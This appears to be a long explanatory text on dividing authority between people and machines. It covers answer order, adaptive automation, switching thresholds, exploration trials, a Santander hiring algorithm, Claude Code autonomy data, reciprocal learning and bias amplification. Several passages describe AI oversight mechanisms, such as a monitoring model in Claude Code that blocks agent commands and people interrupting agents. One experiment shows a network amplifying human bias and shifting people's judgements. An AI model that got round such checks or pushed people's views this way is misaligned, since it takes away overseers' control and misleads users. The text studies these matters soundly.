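Explaining a machine's answer can also make people agree with it more, whether or not it is right. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), people predicted sale prices before and after seeing an AI's prediction. They tended to move closer to the AI's prediction when they saw a standard explanation, which shows how much each input contributed to it, but stayed closer to their own first answer when they saw no explanation.

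Asking people to decide first also has a drawback. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with an AI tool. They either saw the AI's findings from the start or recorded a provisional answer before seeing them. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not make the task take longer.

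Suppose a machine is right in 90 per cent of cases and a person in 80 per cent, with independent errors. They disagree in 26 per cent of cases, and the machine is right in 69 per cent of those. If the person decides first and always keeps her own answer, accuracy is 80 per cent, lower than the machine's 90 per cent alone. If every disagreement goes to a second person who is also right 80 per cent of the time, accuracy rises to 92.8 per cent. Deciding first is therefore most useful when someone else settles the disagreements. The system should refer them automatically, since the radiologists who had already committed themselves were the least inclined to ask.

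## How authority passes back and forth in a cyclic process

In a cyclic process the division of authority changes while the work goes on, whereas a veto or a rule about who answers first can stay in place for years. Something therefore has to trigger each change. The trigger may be the person's choice, a request from the machine, a measurement of how well one side is handling the work, or a set time.

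Engineers call automation adaptable when the person chooses how much of the work it does. *What to Automate* (2013) gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which the pilot can adjust at any time. But the pilot has to notice that a change would help, which is hard for anyone who has stopped following the work. The machine can avoid this problem by requesting help, provided it can detect when it needs help.

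A firm could decide when to shift authority by counting how often people override the machine. Muthusamy and colleagues recommend tracking this, and point out that a high count may indicate a poor model, while a low one may mean that people are not checking. Authority could also shift on a fixed schedule, which needs no measurement. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy compared the two triggers in a 1996 experiment, in which one group switched to manual work at a fixed time and another only after poor monitoring. Both groups improved, so a fixed schedule also worked as a trigger in that task.

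### Act, ask or wait

In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the machine can start an action or pass the work to the other. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research worked out when the machine should take the initiative. His example was LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. It used this estimate to choose whether to open her calendar with a draft appointment, ask whether she wanted one, or do nothing.

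Horvitz gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, but the logic is easier to follow if outcomes are measured in seconds of the user's time. Suppose making an appointment by hand takes her 20 seconds, closing an unwanted calendar takes 10, and answering a question takes 2.

| LookOut's choice | Cost if she wants an appointment | Cost if she does not | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − g) |
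| Ask | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 20 | 0 | 20g |

Waiting wastes the least time on average when g is below 0.1, asking when it is between 0.1 and 0.8, and acting when it is higher. If LookOut could not ask, it should act whenever g is above one third. When g equals one third, acting and waiting each waste 6.7 seconds on average, so asking would never be worthwhile if the question took longer than that to answer.

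The thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on something else, and loses 40 seconds to an unwanted calendar instead of 10, LookOut should act only when the probability that she wants the calendar is at least 95 per cent. If she is in a hurry, and making the appointment by hand is as bad for her as losing 40 seconds instead of 20, it should start asking her at a probability of 5 per cent instead of 10.

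The handover rule for a sentinel transfers a whole case. When LookOut asked the user a question, it transferred much less, because she decided only what she wanted and the program still did the work. LookOut could also do part of a job when it was unsure of the rest. For example, if it could not work out the day of a meeting, it showed the most likely week and left the user to choose the day.

Horvitz also recorded how long several users spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves. They spent longer on longer messages, up to a limit, and LookOut delayed its offers to match. But he reports no comparison of people working with and without LookOut, so the paper offers a method for deciding when to intervene but little evidence of how much it helps. The method also needs g to be calibrated, just as the handover rule needs calibrated confidence.

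### Control that follows workload

In adaptive automation, the system itself changes how much of the work it does, usually in response to the person's workload, her performance or an outside event. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the person's workload within a suitable range. The system takes over tasks when she has too much to do and gives them back when she has too little, since a person with too little to do loses situational awareness.

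In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation, in which the level of automation changes, with fixed automation or manual work. Task performance was better by about 0.35 standard deviations, which would put the average person with adaptive automation ahead of about 64 per cent of people without it. Safety measures, such as noticing critical events, improved by about 0.30 standard deviations, and people's ratings of their own workload fell by about 0.50.

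These figures are best treated as rough. The confidence intervals for all three are exactly 0.5 wide, which would be a strange coincidence if a different set of experiments had measured each outcome. In some of the 35 studies, the person did the switching, so the averages do not show that a machine should do it.

The size of the gains depended on the trigger. Systems that responded to the person's state, such as signs of high workload, brought the largest gains, followed by those that responded to events. Systems that responded to poor performance brought the smallest and least consistent gains, and in work by Sauer and colleagues that Johnson reviews, they sometimes increased people's workload, fatigue and anxiety. A likely reason is that a person feels corrected when the system takes over just after she makes a mistake, and she may have been about to recover by herself. Under high stress,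 people who could choose the level of automation were more self-confident and used more active strategies.

The experiments suggest that adaptive automation is most useful when demand varies a lot. Several found no difference in performance between adaptive and fixed automation when workload was low. In an experiment by Kaber and Endsley, performance on the main task depended mainly on the level of automation, while adaptive periods improved performance on a secondary monitoring task. This fits the idea that the machine's help frees attention for other tasks.

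### What a switch costs

Suppose a translator and a program share a long manual. In the chapter on warranties, correcting one of the program's sentences takes the translator 0.2 minutes longer than writing her own. Taking over costs her 8 minutes, because she has to read back and find out which terms the program has been using. Her advantage covers that cost after

8 / 0.2 = 40 sentences.

If the chapter has 30 sentences left, the switch takes 8 minutes and saves only 6, so she should let the program finish. If it has 100 left, she gains 12 minutes by taking over. If she will need another 8 minutes to set up the program for the next chapter, the break-even point rises from 40 to 80 sentences.

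Often nobody knows how long a difficult stretch will last. A cautious rule is to switch once the time lost by not switching equals the time a switch would take up, which here happens after 40 sentences. In the worst case, the stretch ends just after the switch and the translator has lost 16 minutes, while one who knew its length in advance would have lost 8. For a single switch, a translator who follows the rule therefore never loses more than twice the minimum time.

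Rapid switching is harmful because each change comes before the last one has saved as much time as it took. If the translator and the program swapped every ten sentences, each swap could save at most 2 minutes but would take 8. People also perform worse immediately after a change. Rogers and Monsell (1995) found that volunteers alternating between two simple tasks were slower and made more errors on the first trial after each switch, even when they knew the switch was coming and had time to prepare. The drivers who steered unsteadily for 35 to 40 seconds after taking over would never have steadied if control had changed every half-minute. Frequent changes can also make people distrust the system. Johnson describes users who wondered whether automation that kept changing modes was working properly.

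A single threshold can cause this kind of switching by itself. Suppose a system takes over some of a controller's tasks when her workload rises above 70 on a scale of 100, and gives them back when it falls below 70. Her workload is 75 without help and 55 with it. The system steps in at 75, her workload drops to 55, and the system gives the tasks back. Her workload then returns to 75 and the cycle repeats.

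The remedy is two thresholds with a gap between them, as in a thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20. The gap has to be larger than the change that the switch produces. In the example, the system's help lowers workload by 20 points, so thresholds of 70 and 60 would still cause the cycle. With thresholds of 70 and 40, the system keeps the tasks until her workload falls below 40. Giving them back then raises it to about 60, which is too low to trigger another takeover. A gap also stops small random changes from switching control back and forth, but too wide a gap leaves the work with the less suitable side for longer.

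A designer can also require repeated evidence before changing who is in charge, so that one false alarm does not change who approves actions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval if auto mode, the AI model that checks its commands, blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

### Finding out who decides better

The translator in the example knew that she saved 0.2 minutes a sentence. In an open process, people often have to discover who is better at which cases. Statisticians study this as the two-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has two slot machines with unknown payouts and learns about each one only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks better earns more now, but playing the other may reveal that it is actually better.

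In a cyclic process, choosing whether the person or the machine makes the next decision is a two-armed bandit problem. Suppose an editor lets software choose the books for five newsletters, three of the newsletters sell badly, and she never lets it choose again. Its record stays at two successes in five even if it would have succeeded in 80 per cent of later newsletters. She could discover her mistake only by giving the software more decisions while it still looks weaker than she is.

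These trial decisions lead to extra errors. Suppose a marketing agency has to choose an influencer for each of 10,000 campaigns. Its software would choose well 80 per cent of the time and its marketer 70 per cent, but nobody knows this. The agency gives each of them the same number of trial decisions, then gives the rest to whichever has the better record. The table shows how many more errors to expect than if the software made every choice.

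| Trial decisions each | Extra errors during the trial | Chance of picking the marketer | Expected extra errors afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 30% | 301 | 302 |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 49 | 59 |
| 200 | 20 | 1% | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 100 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 100 |

With ten trials each, the agency keeps the test short but has a 30 per cent chance of relying on the marketer for years. With 1,000 each, it continues to give her decisions long after the answer is clear. About 200 each is best here, but the agency could calculate that only if it already knew roughly how large the difference was.

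In 1933 William Thompson proposed a more flexible method, for choosing between two medical treatments. Applied here, it gives each decision to the human or the machine with a probability equal to the current probability that that side is the better one. Authority then shifts gradually as results come in, and can shift back. Lai and Robbins (1985) showed that any method that works well whatever the true success rates are must keep making extra errors, but that in the best case their total grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions. In the agency's case, going from 10,000 decisions to 20,000 would add only two or three extra errors.

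If each error costs 100 times as much, the cost of all four options in the table rises 100-fold, so 200 trials is still the best choice. A firm that cared only about its average loss would therefore experiment as much in a high-risk process as in a low-risk one.

The difference comes from how much a firm can afford to lose while it is learning. Suppose the agency can bear $5,000 in extra losses during the trial. At $10 an error, it could afford to test each side on 5,000 decisions, far more than it needs. At $1,000 an error, it could afford only 50 decisions each, which leaves a 12 per cent chance of picking the weaker side. In some processes no losses are acceptable, because the people harmed during the trial are not the ones who benefit later. Disasters can also be too rare to learn from. If one side caused a disaster in one decision out of 10,000 and the other in two, a trial with 200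 decisions each would almost certainly include none.

When risk is high, a firm often cannot run enough live trials to find out whether the person or the machine makes better decisions, so it makes sense for the person to keep final authority even in an open process. This supports the rule that Saenz and her co-authors propose, though they do not give it as a reason.

The argument has an important exception, which the 2020 framework does not cover. Learning does not require a real transfer of authority when the outcome also shows how good the rejected option was. The agency cannot learn this way, because it sees how well an influencer does only if it hires her. In breast screening, however, a radiologist and a program can both assess the same scan, and a later biopsy often shows which was right. A hospital can therefore compare them on thousands of scans while only the radiologist's decision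 takes effect.

The best decider may vary between types of case, so each type needs its own trial. With ten types and 200 trial decisions each for the human and the machine on every type, 4,000 of the 10,000 decisions would be experimental. Alternating after every decision would also add the overhead of a switch each time. Alternating in blocks reduces that overhead, and the order of the blocks can be chosen at random, much as the MASAI radiologists rolled a die before each reading session.

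Starting the machine on low-risk cases, as Muthusamy and colleagues advise, also makes the trial cheaper. But the results apply to riskier cases only if the two kinds of case are otherwise similar. A program that does well with small, simple loans may not do well with large, complicated ones.

### The Santander recruitment algorithm

Simón, Revilla and Sáenz, who developed the 2020 framework, also spent four years following a project in which Santander's recruitment department in Spain developed an algorithm for screening job applicants (*Integrating AI in organizations for value creation through Human-AI teaming*, 2024). The department received about 4,000 applications for each sales vacancy and had time to review about 900, in order of arrival. Recruiters read more than 30 applications for every candidate they considered worth a telephone interview.

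The manager began exploring the idea in 2016 and brought in developers from IIC, a Spanish research institute. The project's phases overlapped, but the main changes came in roughly this order.

| Phase | What changed | Who changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the task | The algorithm would predict whether a candidate was valid, not whether she would be a "star"; the bank acquired a new system for collecting applicants' data | The manager, after learning how much data the developers needed |
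| Winning acceptance | Recruiters received regular reports on accuracy and saw each candidate's estimated probability of being valid on their screens | The manager asked for these and the developers supplied them |
| Spreading the method | Two recruiters specialised in AI projects; the team added a motivation test at the start of selection | The manager chose the specialists, and the team revised its routine after discussing what "valid" meant |

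At first the recruiters double-checked the algorithm's predictions in every selection process. One recruiter compared the algorithm to an intern who saves people tedious tasks. The recruiters' opinion of it improved after the developers showed that they would need to read 15 applications instead of 30 to find each valid candidate. Reading 900 applications would then produce about 60 valid candidates instead of 30, or the recruiters could find the same 30 by reading 450.

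That result is promising, but it comes from a single case with no control group, and the developers used their figures to try to persuade the recruiters. The algorithm also learned from candidates the recruiters had already selected, so its accuracy measures how well it predicted the recruiters' judgement, which may differ from how well people would do the job.

Authority did not alternate much either. The recruiters kept final authority throughout, and a human always made the decision to hire. The algorithm determined the order in which people read applications, but recruiters could rearrange interviews when candidates had similar scores. The process was cyclic because the manager and recruiters revised the system itself, changing first the algorithm's task and then their own procedures. The algorithm suited only one type of salesperson, so the bank would need to repeat much of the cycle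 for another type of job.

The project also shows how easily a firm can neglect exploration. If the algorithm puts a good applicant near the bottom of 4,000, nobody reads her application, so nobody discovers the mistake. Recruiters could set aside 45 of their 900 readings for low-ranked applicants picked at random, and would lose at most three of the 60 valid candidates by doing so. The developers wanted to explore more in this way, but one told Simón and colleagues that they could not introduce tests for confirmation bias because these would have taken up staff time, and that the bank had not wanted experiments to interfere with its processes. Experiments carried little risk, since a bad shortlist would have done the bank little harm, but the department lacked the time for them, and slower hiring would have hurt sales at the bank's branches.

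### From approving each step to interrupting

Programmers who work with AI agents exchange control with them far more often than Santander's recruiters did with their algorithm. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code to track how this changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for people with 750 sessions.

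Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around ten sessions stopped it in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. A turn is the work between a user's prompt and the agent's next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. In the terms used above, they replace a fixed check with adaptable automation.

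The rise in interruptions is small in absolute terms, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often. A typical session has about four turns, so interruptions rise from roughly one every five sessions to one every three. People could be carefully monitoring an agent that rarely goes wrong, or they could be interrupting this rarely because they aren't watching most of the time. It is impossible to tell which from the data, because they don't show how many interruptions were needed.

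Experience may not explain the whole change either. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting they preferred. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The records covered people who had signed up in the previous five months, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

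The agent also hands control back to people. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to let the user choose between approaches (35 per cent of cases). People interrupted mainly to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 per cent). Only about 14 per cent of interruptions came from people who wanted to take the next step themselves or had received enough help to continue alone, so most interruptions redirected the agent without taking the work away from it. An AI model classified these reasons, and nobody has shown that the agent asked at the right moments.

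Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20 per cent of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. So authority was divided by type of decision as well as by time.

People who knew the task better delegated more. Each prompt from a novice set off about five actions by the agent, compared with about 12 for an expert. Novices reached a verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, while people rated intermediate or above did so in 28 to 33 per cent. Experts give more precise instructions, which may be why the agent can do more before it needs another one, so novices would not necessarily do better by delegating more. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent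 or the agent corrected the user, so the rating also reflects how the session went.

Stepping in when something goes wrong works only if the damage can be undone. In a separate sample of agents built by its customers, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of actions, such as sending an email to a client, were irreversible. That is one action in 125, and an agent can take more than 100 after a single prompt. Software is also unusually easy to test, which helps people catch mistakes in time. The same change of habits could be more dangerous in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

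Approval fatigue is one reason people delegate more, and Claude Code's default settings now encourage it too. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of its command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. New users therefore start with about as much delegation as experienced users used to choose. Earlier users may have learned what to watch for while approving actions one at a time, and new users will have to learn it some other way.

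## How people and machines learn from each other

In a cyclic process, the person and the machine each learn from a partner that is still learning. Both good ideas and mistakes can spread quickly this way. The organisation scholar James March studied this problem long before most firms used machine learning, by simulating how an organisation and its members learn from each other.

### March's model

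March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, represented reality as 30 questions, each with a right answer of 1 or −1. Fifty people start with a random belief on every question, which can be 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion), so on average they are right about a third of the time. The organisation has a code, meaning its shared procedures, norms and rules, which starts with no opinion on anything. Two kinds of learning then take place in every period:

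- People learn from the code. If the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, she adopts it with probability p₁.
- The code learns from the people who are right on more questions than it is. If most of them disagree with it on a question, it takes over their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)^k, where k is the number who disagree minus the number who agree.

If p₂ is 0.5, a margin of one person changes the code half the time, and a margin of three changes it 87.5 per cent of the time.

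Nobody in the model checks answers against reality. The code improves by copying people who know more overall, and people improve by copying the code, but both copy mistakes along with correct answers. Eventually everyone agrees with the code on every question, and nothing changes after that, even where the shared answer is wrong.

March found that the organisation knows most at that point, by a wide margin, when the code learns quickly from people who learn slowly from the code. Suppose the code has adopted the wrong answer to a question that 17 people have right. If p₁ is 0.9, on average fewer than two of them still hold the right answer after one period. If p₁ is 0.1, about six still hold it after ten periods, and they can correct the code if they are right on more questions overall than it is. Learning quickly from the code makes each person better informed at first, because the code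 is right more often than the average person, but it also removes the disagreement that the code needs to improve.

March found that a mixture of fast and slow learners ends up knowing more than a uniform group with the same average rate. New employees can have a similar effect, since the code has not yet shaped their beliefs. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's simulation, found that a low level of staff turnover reduces the harm from fast learning, and that free experimentation helps if it is not excessive.

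An editor and a program that recommends books can get stuck in the same way. If the program retrains on her choices every week and she accepts most of its suggestions, they will soon agree, whether or not readers agree with them. March's result suggests that the program should learn quickly from her, while its suggestions should change her taste only slowly. Unlike March's employees, the editor has sales figures, which can reveal a mistake that she and the program share. The danger of such mistakes is therefore greatest where results arrive late or are hard to interpret.

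### Adding machine learners

*Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues, 2021) extended March's approach to organisations that also have machine-learning systems. People can adjust these systems, and the organisation can rely on the knowledge the systems produce. The simulations gave three main results.

The first was that machine learning can reduce an organisation's need for people to explore new ideas. In March's model, slow learners are valuable because they preserve alternatives. A machine that finds its own patterns in data can presumably supply some of those alternatives, so it does less harm if people agree with each other sooner.

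The second result was that people's adjustments to the machines are largely beneficial, but can become less beneficial or even harmful under certain conditions. March's model illustrates one way this could happen. If a manager "corrects" a program whenever it contradicts what the firm believes, she removes errors, but also the cases in which the program was right and the firm was wrong.

The third result was that relying on knowledge from machines can help in turbulent environments, where the right answers keep changing, but only if the organisation invests heavily in setting up the machines and coordinates them well with its people. Turbulence is a serious problem in March's original model too, because once everyone agrees with the code, nobody holds the beliefs that become correct when the world changes.

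The arrangement that works best in these simulations depends on their assumptions. In later simulations by Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, organisations performed best when people and artificial assistants influenced each other's learning equally, whereas March's best case was very unequal. The same group's *Organizational Learning and Enactment* found that the best way to coordinate people and AI depends largely on how the people learn. A firm therefore cannot use these models to choose a learning rate, but it can heed the warning about early agreement.

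In *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (2021), Sturm, Koppe and colleagues analysed the digital records of human traders and a learning system that traded alongside them at Allianz Global Investors. They found that learning in both directions can increase trading performance, apparently through a virtuous cycle. The study was exploratory and covered one firm, and it is hard to separate learning from other changes over the same period using records of past trades.

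### One round in Fusion

In reciprocal human-machine learning, the most developed attempt to build such a process, an expert and a program classify the same material and repeatedly exchange feedback. Schwartz, Te'Eni and Yahav (2023), in *Reciprocal Human Machine Learning (RHML)*, trace the idea to theories of how people learn in pairs and to Havruta, the Jewish tradition of studying with a partner. Te'eni, Zagalsky and colleagues (2023), in *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning*, put it into practice with Fusion, a system for classifying text messages. They developed Fusion with experts studying drug trafficking and hacker attacks on online forums.

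Suppose an expert wants to find professional hackers among the amateurs on a forum, and the next message offers stolen passwords for sale. One round then has these parts:

| | Expert | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Information received | The message, the program's classification and information about how it reached it | The text of the message and the expert's feedback |
| Feedback given | Her own classification and knowledge of the field | Its classification and an explanation |
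| What changes | Her idea of what makes a hacker professional | The model it uses to classify later messages |

If the program and the expert disagree, the program may have missed the meaning of a slang term, or the expert may have overlooked a pattern across thousands of messages. They may also disagree because the category "professional" is too vague. An expert who discovers this has to define the category better, and this kind of work makes a process open.

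In *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zagalsky, Te'eni and colleagues found that experts clearly improved a program's classifications over time, while both the experts and the program developed their knowledge of the categories. Te'eni and colleagues then followed how people and the machine learned through eight cycles in two experiments. In *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues had two cybersecurity experts use the software to classify 6,651 messages from a hackers' forum. Detection became more accurate, and the experts' understanding improved, as measured by concept maps (diagrams of how they thought the ideas fitted together). The maps described professional hackers by their capabilities, intent and behaviour.

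The evidence that the program learned is stronger than the evidence that the experts did. A better concept map shows that an expert's thinking has changed, but not that she would classify messages better on her own. Experts who read thousands of hackers' messages would probably learn something even without the program. To measure what the program adds, researchers would have to compare experts who use it with experts who read the same messages without it.

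Each cycle also takes up the expert's time. *Optimizing Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning Decisions* (Fruchter, 2025) models the balance between better decisions and the cost of learning, and finds a point after which further learning costs more than it is worth. Suppose a cycle costs $1,000, the firm expects 10,000 more messages and each error costs $5. One percentage point of accuracy then prevents 100 errors and saves $500, so a cycle has to add at least two points to cover its cost. If the first four cycles add 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, the third breaks even and the fourth loses money. The model also allows for the decay of knowledge, which matters on a forum where slang and methods change.

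Correcting a program is also different from guarding against its mistakes. *Humanwashing* (2026), which criticises loose talk of a "human in the loop", accepts that this kind of learning is a real loop but points out that it is not designed to provide oversight. An expert's correction improves later classifications, but the one she corrected may already have taken effect. She can therefore guard against mistakes only if the process gives her time to stop a decision.

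### Measuring learning on both sides

*Human as a Knowledge Augmenter in Human–AI Interaction* (Cha, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both the doctors and the image-recognition model they labelled chest X-rays for. None of the 127 doctors were radiologists. One group had to tell normal from abnormal X-rays, and the other had to tell oedema (fluid in the lungs) from pneumonia.

In each of four rounds, the doctor took a test, studied seven X-rays from the model's training data for 12 seconds each and then labelled 30 new ones. The model retrained on all the labels it had so far. About half the doctors saw the correct diagnosis with each of the seven X-rays, and the others saw no diagnoses. The table shows how far the doctors who saw diagnoses, and the models they trained, were ahead at the end, in standard deviations with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

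| Task | Doctors' advantage | Models' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.27) | 0.55 (0.11 to 0.98) |
| Oedema or pneumonia | 1.01 (0.58 to 1.54) | 1.02 (0.59 to 1.55) |

With an advantage of 1.01, the average doctor who saw diagnoses outperformed about 84 per cent of those who did not see them. The result for models on the first task is less certain than it looks, because those models were already 0.34 ahead before any doctor labelled anything. On the second task, the models started level. Cha also replaced the doctors with a second program, which learned from the examples but did not noticeably improve the main model.

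The experiment shows that 28 examples can make a doctor a better teacher. It is weaker evidence that people learn from machines, because the doctors learned from correct diagnoses in the data set, not from the model. The model, a small network that processed images of 64 by 64 pixels, was also far simpler than the programs hospitals use.

People can also learn from a machine how to give it clearer input. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (2025) describes a motorised hand brace that infers from the body's signals whether its wearer wants to open or close her hand. A display shows her the classifier's internal state, and she practises until her two signals are easier to tell apart. The classifier then retrains on the clearer signals, and the cycle can repeat. Adapting to the machine's limits helps her as long as the signals serve her purpose. An editor who adapted in the same way,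 by learning to choose only the books her software could categorise, would produce a worse newsletter.

### Feedback that credits the wrong party

*Socioduality* (2026) notes that two sides that keep responding to each other can come to agree, but can also diverge or stagnate. One cause is coupled feedback, which can lead people to abandon sound judgements, as with the analyst whose research report failed because of the algorithm. The problem is worst when one partner is much better than the other. Suppose a person is right 95 per cent of the time and a machine 60 per cent, independently, and their joint work fails if either is wrong. The person was then right in 88 per cent of the failures and the machine in only 7 per cent, so a person who changes her methods after every failure usually abandons something that worked.

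A firm can avoid this by changing one side's work at a time. Suppose a bookshop's software starts choosing different titles for the newsletter while the editor starts writing in a new style. Sales rise from 20 to 23 per thousand readers, and both changes seem to have helped. To check, the shop sends each combination of old or new title selection and old or new writing style to a random quarter of its readers.

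| Books sold per thousand readers | Old titles | New titles |
|---|---|---|
| Old style | 20 | 26 |
| New style | 17 | 23 |

The new titles add six sales and the new style loses three, so the editor should return to her old style. This test is easy to run for a newsletter, but it needs many more cases when results vary a lot, and it is impossible when nobody can separate the two contributions.

If a case has a right answer, showing a person that answer alongside her own judgement and the machine's may be enough for her to learn which of them is better at which cases. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that only ten had conditions in which participants were told the right answers. The typical study consisted of 30 trials in one session, without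 practice. The table shows how much better or worse person and AI performed together than the better of the two did alone, in standard deviations.

| | No feedback on the right answer | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies where the AI explained its answers | −0.31 | +0.30 |

The difference between studies with and without feedback is 0.34 overall (credible interval −0.01 to 0.69) and 0.60 where the AI gave explanations (0 to 0.94). There was no clear difference where the AI gave no explanations. This pattern fits the idea that an explanation helps only if people can find out when to believe it. But the studies also differed in other ways, and none of them varied feedback experimentally. Feedback is a promising remedy, and a simple experiment could test it by giving it to a random half of participants.

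### Outcomes that nobody sees

When people and machines work in sequence, there is often no feedback on rejected cases, such as the loans a bank refuses. Errors that lead to rejection therefore last longer than errors that lead to acceptance. If a machine that screens job applicants overrates one type, the firm hires some of them and discovers the error, but if it underrates them, the firm hires none and gets no evidence that the machine was wrong.

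Filtering also distorts what a recruiter learns from the people she does see. Suppose half of all applicants have a degree, half have experience, and the two are independent. Of those with both, 90 per cent would do well in the job, compared with 60 per cent of those with only one and 10 per cent of those with neither.

| Would do well in the job | With a degree | Without a degree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
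| All applicants | 75% | 35% | 40 points |
| After the machine rejects those with neither | 75% | 60% | 15 points |

Among applicants who pass the filter, everyone without a degree has experience, so a degree seems to matter much less than it does. A recruiter who judges by these applicants might ask the developers to ignore degrees, and a machine retrained on the firm's own employees would also give degrees less weight. Either change would make the filter worse. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (2016) models how people and algorithms shape the data each receives, and uses the term "blind spots" for what this process hides from them.

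The basic remedy is to let some rejected cases through, as Santander's recruiters could have done with a few low-ranked applicants. These cases need not be chosen completely at random. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman built a screening algorithm that gives extra points to applicants whose outcomes it predicts with less certainty, such as those with unusual backgrounds. In a test on a large company's past applications, it selected a more diverse group than the firm's recruiters had, and its candidates were more likely to be hired. A standard algorithm also improved on the recruiters' hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

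When a firm or court would not let cases through just to learn from them, differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing outcomes. If two loan officers receive similar applications at random, and one rejects 40 per cent while the other rejects 20 per cent, the lenient officer's extra loans show roughly how half of the strict officer's rejected applicants would have repaid. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to study judges' bail decisions in New York. It provides no outcomes for people whom even the most lenient officer or judge turns down. In breast screening, cancer registries largely fill this gap.

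### Biases that grow

A small bias can grow when a machine learns it from people and other people then learn it from the machine. Glickman and Sharot tested this with 1,401 participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). In the main experiment, 50 people looked at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group was on average more happy or more sad. They answered "sad" about 53 per cent of the time, although the two answers should have been equally common. A neural network trained on their 5,000 judgements classified groups as sad about 65 per cent of the time.

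A program optimised for accuracy can exaggerate a bias. If 53 per cent of the labels are "sad" and the program can find no other pattern in them, it gets the most labels right by answering "sad" every time. The Glickman and Sharot network could partly distinguish the faces, so it did not answer "sad" every time.

New participants then judged the faces, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer about 33 per cent of the time when the network disagreed with them, compared with about 11 per cent when another person did. Their share of "sad" answers rose from 50 per cent when they worked alone to 56 per cent when they worked with the network. This bias of about six points compares with about three in the first group. People who interacted only with other people showed no comparable rise.

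Whether a bias keeps growing depends on two numbers. Let b be people's bias, a the factor by which the machine multiplies it and w the fraction of the distance that people move towards the machine. After one round, their bias is

(1 − w)b + wab = b(1 + w(a − 1)).

The bias grows whenever a is above 1, and w determines only how fast. If a is 2 and w is 0.4, the bias grows by 40 per cent a round, so a bias of three points reaches about 16 after five rounds. The experiment followed a single pass from people to machine and back, so it does not show that growth would continue at this rate. Growth could not continue indefinitely, because answers cannot exceed 100 per cent.

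The same influence can be useful. In another experiment, which used moving dots, people who worked with an accurate algorithm became more accurate. Those who worked with a biased one underestimated how much it affected them, so asking people whether a machine has influenced them is a poor safeguard. Glickman and Sharot also tested a commercial-style image generator, Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent showed white men. After seeing such pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38 per cent of the time, up from 32 per cent.

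The best remedy is to bring a below 1 by training the machine on verified answers. In the faces experiment, a network trained on correct labels did not acquire the bias. Many open processes have no verified answers, because the quality of a supplier or a newsletter is partly a matter of judgement. For these processes, a firm can keep a group of people who judge some cases without seeing the machine's output. Their judgements show whether other people are drifting towards the machine, and provide training data that the machine has not influenced. The group may have its own biases, but the loop will not enlarge them.

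### Loss of skill

A person can also lose abilities that the machine takes over. The clearest warning of this is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors there use a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres began using AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but only for some examinations, depending on the date.

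The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
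| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

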